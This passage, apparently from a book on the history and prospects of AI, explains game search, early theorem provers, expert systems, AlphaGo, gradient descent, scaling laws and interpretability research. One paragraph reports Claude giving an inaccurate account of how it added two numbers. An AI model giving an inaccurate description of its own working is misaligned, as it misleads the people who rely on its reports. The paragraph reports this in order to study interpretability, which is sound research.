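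Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The program keeps two numbers as it searches: alpha, the best score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. Once a branch cannot produce a score between the two, the program abandons it. It still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would have found.

The saving is greatest when the program happens to examine the best move first in every position. To establish the final score, it must then show that White can get at least that much, which takes one good move at each of White's turns but all seven of Black's replies, or 1 × 7 × 1 × 7 = 49 final positions. It must also show that Black can hold White to that score, which takes all seven of White's moves but only one good reply to each, or 7 × 1 × 7 × 1 = 49. The line in which both sides play their best moves belongs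 to both sets, so the total is 49 + 49 − 1 = 97, or about 4 per cent of the full 2,401.

Hart and Edwards (1961), in *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*, give the general formula, which they credit to a colleague named Levin. With *b* moves in each position and an even number *n* of levels, the best case is 2*b*^(*n*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *b*ⁿ. The exponent is halved, so a program can search almost twice as deep with the same amount of computation. At eight levels, the chess master's program would have had 5,764,801 final positions, and perfect pruning would have left 4,801. Real programs do worse because the best move is not known in advance. In an example by Hart and Edwards with the moves in no special order, the program had to examine 27 positions out of 40. When Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, put the moves of another small tree in perfect order, 17 out of 81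 were enough, which matches the formula.

McCarthy noticed the basic idea of alpha-beta pruning in 1956. In a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, he lists Turing and Shannon among the early chess programmers who had missed it. Yet every human player prunes this way, including, he remarked, the programmers who had left it out of their programs. He concluded that people are bad at noticing their own methods of thinking, and that a method that seems obvious once pointed out may take years to find. He also thought the method was objective, in that any good player, "man, machine, or Martian", must use alpha-beta or something equivalent.

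### Proving theorems

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It worked backwards from the theorem, as students often do. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and tried to prove "if B then C". It also tried substituting new expressions for the letters in theorems it already had. These methods are heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a proof.

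Newell and his colleagues tested the program on the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38. It took 12 minutes to prove that if neither P nor Q is true, then P is not true, and it failed to prove another theorem after 23 minutes. Newell and his colleagues defended heuristics by arguing that an exhaustive procedure would need thousands of years to prove the first of these theorems.

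The logician Hao Wang objected that they had compared their program with a particularly inefficient procedure. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960), he used results from mathematical logic to design a better one. Each of its rules removes one logical word from the statement, until only letters remain on either side of an arrow that means "implies". Such a line is valid if the same letter appears on both sides. The theorem about P and Q reduces to "P implies P or Q", which is valid because P appears on both sides. Since every step removes a logical word, the procedure always finishes, with either a proof or a counterexample.

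Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which it spent reading the input and printing the results. It took about three seconds to prove the theorem that had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, and six to prove one that the Logic Theorist had failed to prove after 23 minutes. Wang used a different computer, so the times are not a fair comparison of the methods. Most of the Logic Theorist's 14 failures came from a lack of time or memory, which a better computer would have eased. But Newell and his colleagues knew that one of the 14 was a theorem its methods could never prove. Wang's methods, which were not based on the way students look for proofs, could prove it.

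Neither approach went far beyond elementary logic. In the richer logic that most of mathematics needs, no procedure is certain to finish. By 1971, after ten years of work, McCarthy judged that theorem provers were only on the verge of being useful, and only in a few very formal branches of mathematics. Among other things, they lacked a good way to use examples to guide the reasoning.

### A program that adjusted its own judgement

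A search that stops before the end of the game is only as good as its scores for the positions where it stops. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that calculated each score as a weighted sum, score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* measures a feature of the position, such as the advantage in kings, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied the features and had the program find the weights. One method was to go through games in books and adjust the weights until the program's choices matched, as often as possible, the moves that experts considered good. The program also stored positions it had analysed so that it could reuse their scores.

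Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. This shows that a program can outperform its author. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, but in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two leading players. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described much better learning methods but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work nevertheless gave people the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

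McCarthy found a weakness in Samuel's checkers program that practice could not fix. In checkers, one black king in the right place can pin down two white men. If White leaves it there while the other pieces become kings, Black will eventually win by outnumbering White on the rest of the board. The loss is too many moves away for the search to find, and nobody could tell the program about the danger because no setting of its weights expressed the idea. A programmer could rewrite the code to include it, but McCarthy compared this to "educating humans through brain surgery". A system can learn only what it can represent, and Samuel had fixed that when he chose the form of the sum.

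### An expert's rules without the expert's common sense

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, in the 1970s. Expert systems are programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, using several hundred rules of the form "if the organism has this stain, this shape and this pattern of growth, then it is probably a streptococcus". It worked backwards from a possible diagnosis to the rules that would support it, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. Each rule had a number for the strength of the evidence. Two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 that favoured the same conclusion gave a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

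In a trial published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings. Five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, and a medical student scored 30 per cent. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, but they do show that a program with a few hundred explicit rules could perform comparably to specialists on this narrow task.

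McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events in time. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) gives an example of a question that nobody could ask the program, which is what to do for today's patient, given that yesterday's patient had the same symptoms and died. The omission could be dangerous. In an earlier critique, McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would prescribe only two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera, although the patient would die of fluid loss long before the course ended. The experts whom the programmers interviewed knew about death, but the framework for their rules had no place for it. MYCIN was therefore safe only with a user who had common sense, and hospitals never adopted it for routine use.

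### Deep Blue

Chess programs improved mainly through faster search. A program from Northwestern University reached a master's rating in 1977 by examining hundreds of thousands of positions for each move. Twenty years later, IBM's Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips to search an average of 126 million positions a second (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. Such a search reached an average depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and went much further along lines in which one player's replies were forced.

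An earlier version of Deep Blue, with fewer than half as many chips, lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. The improved machine beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. After the first match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. He admitted his mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

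Deep Blue used detailed chess knowledge as well as the brute-force search it is known for. After its 1996 defeat, its builders decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function, the part that scores positions. It recognised about 8,000 features, which the team had mostly devised and weighted by hand with help from grandmasters. For example, a rook gets about half the credit for an open line when the pawn in front of it can capture, because the line may soon open. Campbell and colleagues report that this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

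When the team used an automatic method to check the hand-set weights for pawns sheltering the king, it found that they were consistently too low. The evaluation was also built into the chips, so nobody could add a feature once the chips were made. Everything from the features to the chips was useless for anything except chess.

### McCarthy's rule and the game of Go

In 1971 McCarthy compared programs for four games. The best kalah program beat any human, checkers programs were strong, chess programs played at the level of a club player, and the best Go program lost to novices. He attributed this order to how well programmers understood the mechanisms each game required. Kalah has few moves and no long-range strategy, so short-term tactics and speed are enough. Checkers involves some strategy, but the tree is narrow enough for deep search to make up for what the program lacks. He later generalized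 this explanation, treating failure or heavy computation as a sign that programmers don't fully understand the mechanisms a problem requires.

On this view, Deep Blue's victory partly reflected ignorance of the mechanisms behind human play. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published weeks after the match, he wrote that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. His best illustration of the missing mechanisms is an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis. White can win by walking the king around a wall of pawns and capturing one from behind. Black's king can't interfere, because if it leaves a certain group of eight squares, a white pawn will reach the far side and become a queen. A person sees this and stops thinking about Black's individual moves, so the problem would be no harder if the walk were four moves longer. Berliner had argued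 that a program looking five moves ahead would miss the plan. When McCarthy gave the position to several programs in 1989, all of them solved it by search alone in three to twenty seconds.

Some people would reply that humans also use brute force without being aware of it, because billions of neurons work in parallel. McCarthy answered that the plan itself needs no such computation, though he allowed that it might help a player think of the plan. His comparison with Deep Blue is sound for the number of positions each player examines but much less secure for total computation, because a rough estimate based on counting synapses gives the brain hundreds of trillions of operations a second or more.

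Go was a harder test than chess. A player has about 40 possible moves in a chess position and 361 at the start of a game of Go, so looking four moves ahead leads to about 2.6 million positions in chess and 17 billion in Go. Scoring a Go position is also harder, because counting the stones is a poor guide to who is ahead. McCarthy thought the missing mechanism was partition. Human players divide the board into groups of stones, analyse each group separately, and then consider how the groups affect one another. Nobody knew how to program partition well. In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and predicted that AI research would overcome it sooner or later.

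### Search with learned judgement

The prediction came true nine years later, though not in the way his rule suggested. Programmers had already brought Go programs up to the level of strong amateurs by having the computer play out thousands of partly random games from a position and count the wins. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks. The policy network, which DeepMind first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, gave a probability that each move was the right one. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position.

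AlphaGo used the networks to decide where to search. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly worked its way down the tree, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is its probability according to the policy network, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this move, and *c* is a constant. A move that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried scores well at first. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks and the average result counts for more. When the search reached a new position, the program estimated its value and used the estimate to update the averages of all the moves that had led there. After many thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had tried most often.

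In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

AlphaZero, its successor, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It trained a single network to predict both the moves its search would choose and the eventual winner. The same method, with a separate network for each game, produced programs stronger than the best existing ones in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

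These results support part of what McCarthy said about chess. He had insisted that champions could be beaten with far less search than Deep Blue used, and AlphaZero searched about two thousand times fewer positions per second. Its computation did not fall in the same proportion, because its network performs billions of arithmetic operations to evaluate each position.

McCarthy had written that programs' abilities correspond to the mechanisms their designers understand well enough to put in, but DeepMind's success contradicted this. Its engineers understood the search, but they did not program partition and could not have written down how the network judged a position. A gap in a program's performance may still mean, as McCarthy held, that its designers are missing some mechanism, but they can close the gap without understanding that mechanism.

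The lack of understanding can matter in practice. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program of the same general type in 14 games out of 15. He used a trick that other software had found by searching for the program's weaknesses. He surrounded a large ring of the program's stones, and the program did not detect the danger until too late, though most amateurs would have noticed it. The network had not learned quite the same concept of a group of stones that human players have.

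Researchers have since removed the search almost entirely. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team trained a network with 270 million weights on ten million chess games, using Stockfish's estimates of each possible move's strength. To play, the network scores every legal move once and picks the best, without calculating any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster strength. Two other researchers later matched it with a network that needed about a thirtieth of the computation. So scoring some 40 moves once each can replace a search through billions of positions, at least at this level. However, the first network learned from estimates that Stockfish had produced by searching. It also receives only the current position, so it can draw a winning game by repeating moves.

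### From one game to other tasks

A program that plays chess better than any human refutes the claim that chess requires something no machine can have. McCarthy suggested that philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible even in principle consider the steady improvement of chess programs. But this success also shows that chess requires less than people had supposed. Psychologists once used a rat's skill in mazes to measure its intelligence. McCarthy observed that a simple program can run a maze better than any rat or human, yet nobody would call it especially intelligent, because it needs so few of the mechanisms that intelligence involves.

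Even within a game, people can easily read too much into good play. During the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a strange sacrifice that left Kasparov wondering whether a human had interfered or the machine had shown creativity. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* reports that one of Deep Blue's engineers later explained the move as a glitch.

Methods carry over to new tasks better than skills do. Alpha-beta pruning works for any problem that requires planning for the worst case, and AlphaZero's training method worked for three different games, although a network trained on Go cannot play chess. But AlphaZero's method depends on exact rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned how a game responds to its moves without being given the rules. It still needed a clear score and extensive practice, which a doctor choosing a treatment for meningitis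 does not have.

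## Mechanisms found by training and not understood first

The systems that now write programs and answer medical questions learned by adjusting weights, as AlphaZero did, but from text and graded attempts at problems. McCarthy had not planned for this route. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he named two approaches and thought each should eventually succeed. One was to learn how the human intellect works and simulate it. The other was to study the problems that anyone with goals faces in the world, and write programs to solve them. Both start from understanding, whereas today's engineers start from a measure of success and a procedure that changes the program until the measure improves.

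### Gradient descent

The usual procedure is gradient descent. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single weight *w*, and its only example is a two-kilometre ride that cost £6. With *w* = 1 it predicts £2, so the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is 16. The slope of the squared error tells the procedure which way to move *w*. From calculus, the slope is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2, which is −16 when *w* = 1. A negative slope means that raising *w* lowers the error. The procedure subtracts a small multiple of the slope, here 0.05:

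*w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The prediction is now £3.60 and the squared error 5.76. At the new point the slope is −9.6, so the next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the prediction to £4.56. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining shortfall, and after ten steps the prediction is £5.98. A step can also be too large. With a multiple of 0.3, the first step would take *w* from 1 to 5.8 and the prediction to £11.60, and every further step would increase the error.

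A large language model has billions or trillions of weights and learns from trillions of words, but the steps are the same. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, calculates the slope for every weight in a single backward pass through the network. Gradient descent uses these slopes to find a direction in which to move all the weights at once, whereas evolution had to try variations blindly. The procedure isn't specific to taxis, so the programmer doesn't need a theory of fares, but the network must be flexible enough to represent the answer.

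### What a network can represent

Samuel's checkers program could not learn some dangers because no setting of its weights could express them. Neural networks escape this limit, at least on paper. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved the first versions of the universal approximation theorem, which Landgrebe and Smith state in a general form. It concerns networks with one layer of units between input and output:

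g(*x*) = *C*σ(*Ax* + *b*)

Here *x* is a list of *n* input numbers. The weights in *A* and the constants in *b* turn it into *k* numbers, one for each unit. The function σ, which can be any continuous function of one variable, acts on each of these separately, and the weights in *C* combine the results into *m* outputs. The theorem is that if σ is not a polynomial, then for all *n* and *m*, every continuous function *f* from a closed and bounded region *K* of the input space to lists of *m* numbers, and every ε > 0, some choice of *k*, *A*, *b* and *C* makes g(*x*) differ from *f*(*x*) by less than ε everywhere in *K*. If σ is a polynomial, there are some *K*, *f* and ε for which no such choice exists.

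A simple case shows why. Suppose there is one input, and σ is zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Then σ(*x* − 1) − 2σ(*x* − 2) + σ(*x* − 3) is a triangular bump that is zero up to *x* = 1, rises to a height of 1 at *x* = 2, and is zero again from *x* = 3 onwards. A row of such bumps with suitable heights can match any line drawn by joining dots, and with enough dots the line follows any continuous curve as closely as one likes.

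As Landgrebe and Smith stress, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent with a finite set of examples may never find them. The theorem also puts no limit on *k*. With ten dots along each of a hundred inputs, the joined-up construction would need 10¹⁰⁰ dots. Nor does the theorem constrain what the network does outside *K*. A big enough table of stored answers could approximate the same functions, so the theorem cannot explain why a trained network ever copes with an input that was missing from its examples. Even Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. People have had to find out whether training finds good weights by trying it.

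### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, and 0.69 if *p* was 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable in that context. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token in it.

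Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports the explanation of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, that the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model will be better at continuing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" if it has some knowledge of geography. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but claims about what a system can do don't depend on how much data it needed.

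After this first stage, called pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. For example, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. If two are correct, the average is 0.25. The method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek subtracts this average from each score and rescales the results. Training then makes the tokens of the two correct solutions more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those of the six incorrect ones less probable, in proportion to 0.25. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. But if all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which pretraining on human text provides.

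Reinforcement learning at first added little to the computation used to train language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the amount at 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of the computation for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on its model o3 as on o1.

### Scaling laws

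Companies were willing to spend so much on training because its results had proved predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources its developers put in. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to language models:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average error per token, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Researchers who later refitted the data got somewhat different constants, but the equation kept the same form.

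The formula settled the practical question of how to divide computation between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers with more computation increase the size of the model faster than the amount of data, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computation, it gives 1.94. DeepMind trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Adding weights and data dependably reduces the error, but each further reduction takes more computation. Ten times Chinchilla's weights and data would take a hundred times the computation and bring the error down only to 1.81.

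The error is also a poor predictor of particular skills. Performance on many benchmarks has jumped abruptly while the error fell smoothly, so a developer could forecast the next model's error without knowing what the model would be able to do.

In 2025 and 2026 researchers looked for similar laws in reinforcement learning. One proposal is

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the average reward after an amount of computation *C*, *R*₀ the reward at the start, *A* the ceiling and *B* the steepness of the climb. When *C* equals *C*mid, the model has made half of the possible gain. The ceiling depends on the recipe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a ceiling of 0.61 for its own recipe, higher than for the others it compared, and warns that methods which lead at small scale can fall behind at large scale.

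*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs stop long before the curve flattens, and that a straight line against the logarithm of *C* describes them about as well. Both formulas fit the data they were made from almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the computation in that data, and less reliable in coding and planning, but companies increase computation tenfold from one model to the next. Scaling laws still help developers choose between training recipes and set the size of a model, but they are a weak basis for predicting abilities several generations ahead.

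### The bitter lesson and its author's doubts

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from such results in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), before the largest language models existed. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. As computation gets cheaper, general methods that can make use of it, namely search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. The lesson is bitter because the programs that lose are the ones built on what researchers understood. His examples included chess, Go and a 1970s speech recognition competition, in which statistical methods that did far more calculation beat programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

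The history only partly fits Sutton's rule. Deep Blue relied on its hand-made features as well as its fast search. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praises also have a human insight built in, that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. His rule works better as advice about which knowledge to supply, since knowledge of how to learn tends to keep its value as computers improve, while knowledge of the subject matter tends to lose it. In Training Data's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton likewise says that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as these scale with computation.

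Many people took the essay as a justification for ever larger language models, but Sutton regards them as both a positive and a negative example. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on what people have written, and the internet is finite. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the deeper objection that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and has no goal, so nothing counts as the right thing for it to say. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace language models. Patel replied that reinforcement learning does give models a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of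 an assumption can be calculated, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

Patel's argument about goals is stronger, because Sutton's description fits only pretraining and current models go through much more than that. Sutton's objection that a model's weights never change while people are using it is harder to answer. A model can use the information it is given, but it does not keep learning as an employee does. Sutton has an interest in this question because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. His remedy is also for machines to learn more, so the two disagree about which kind of training will work, not about whether training can replace understanding.

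### McCarthy's "No"

In his 2004 slides on human-level AI, McCarthy asked whether more of the same would be enough, such as another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed, more hand-written facts, or bigger neural nets. He answered "No" and thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

Today's largest neural networks differ from earlier ones in design as well as size. A well-known 1998 network for reading handwritten digits had about 60,000 weights, while today's largest models have trillions. Most of these models are transformers, a 2017 design whose attention layers move information between positions in a text. When Kaplan's team compared transformers with the leading older design, from 1997, the older networks made little use of anything more than about a hundred tokens back, and making them larger did not fix this. Developers also added pretraining on general text and reinforcement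 learning on graded attempts.

McCarthy was asking for different ideas. He wanted ways to represent common-sense knowledge, so that a program could reason about the effects of actions, about what would have happened otherwise, and about things with no sharp definition, such as the welfare of a chicken. His favourite illustration was an exam question on how to find the height of a building with a barometer. One can measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but one can also drop the barometer and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant. Language models discuss such cases fluently, though no programmer encoded the knowledge this requires. The barometer puzzle is famous, so a good answer to that one proves little. The ideas that mattered made it easier for training to find representations, instead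 of specifying them by hand.

In the same slides, McCarthy granted that neural networks "should work eventually" if they take a more general approach, and that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how. So he was wrong more about which approach was ahead than about what was possible. He also wrote that a human-level system must not depend on people to revise its concepts in the light of experience. That requirement still looks relevant, and it is close to Sutton's complaint about weights that never change.

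### A network whose method people recovered

A trained network is a mechanism in which every step is arithmetic, and an engineer can print out every intermediate number. But engineers usually lack a description of the mechanism short enough for a person to follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover one after training, and they have succeeded most fully with small networks.

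Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed the test, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

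The network had found a method based on trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 equal divisions to the circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations and going past 112 takes care of itself. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The steps are:

1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Combine them by the school identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
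3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would not clearly separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

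The evidence that the network works this way is strong. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) inside it. The two coefficients are nearly equal, and the identity requires them to be equal. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also found that the trigonometric method had been growing steadily well before the test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

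*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained how training produces this mechanism, using a simpler network. During training, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine the winner by favouring one frequency in strength and alignment. Each neuron then gives a noisy signal at a single frequency, and the errors cancel when the network adds the signals, much as in a majority vote.

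*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network trained to multiply on the same kind of clock uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 4 = 3⁶, which is 1. The network's method had seemed messier than this because researchers had analyzed it with the wrong mathematical tool. A network can therefore look unintelligible because the people studying it have not yet found the right description.

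### Tracing computation inside large models

Researchers can check their findings about clock arithmetic against an exact theory, but most of what a language model does has no such theory. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features affected which others, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

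When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento". So the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operates.

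Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. This description was wrong, so asking a model how it works cannot replace examining its internal computation.

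This research leaves large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what happened in the model. They took the behaviour of the attention layers as given. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. The substitute models used in the analysis are also imperfect. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59 per cent token accuracy for the best one in its replication. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the page that collects this research, still opened in late 2025 with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

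Some specialists have since lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of immediate practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms fully. The change was partly due to urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more.

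Other researchers became more hopeful in the same months. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so much of the field had given up on neurons and used substitutes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama model responds to both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

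Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that short descriptions fit neurons well and that people can predict when neurons will fire. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and suggests, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if he is right, a description of every neuron would not explain how billions of them together produce a proof or a diagnosis, just as the roundworm's wiring diagram did not explain its behaviour.

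### Premise 3 restated

Premise 3 was that people can find the mechanisms of intelligence, by understanding them or otherwise. Experience with trained networks shows that "otherwise" can mean setting up an automatic search that finds mechanisms, which people may understand later, only in part, or not at all. In this form the premise has far better support than the Dartmouth conjecture had, because engineers no longer have to describe an ability before they can build it.

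Mechanisms found by training are usually harder to verify than mechanisms people understand. Anyone who knows how alpha-beta pruning works can prove that it never changes the result of a search. With a trained network, people usually have to rely on tests, which cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. Training also requires either examples to predict or a score to raise. Mathematics and programming have plenty of both, in the form of text and checkable problems. For work whose results take years to appear, or on which good judges disagree, people have to find a usable measure of success before training can begin.

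## Objections from mathematics: Gödel's theorem and computational difficulty

Engineers mostly have to judge trained networks by tests, which show only what a machine has managed so far, so a mathematical proof that no machine could match people would outweigh any number of good scores. Two arguments are meant to provide such a proof. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no computer can do what human mathematicians do, which would refute premise 2. More recently, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists argued that learning human-like behaviour from examples would take an impossible amount of computation. Their argument disputes premise 3 but not premise 2.

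### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated precisely enough that a computer can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including 0 = 1.

In 1931 Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof in a formal system F a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. For any F that covers the elementary arithmetic of whole numbers, he then constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out in F. That amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it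 cannot prove G, and G is true.

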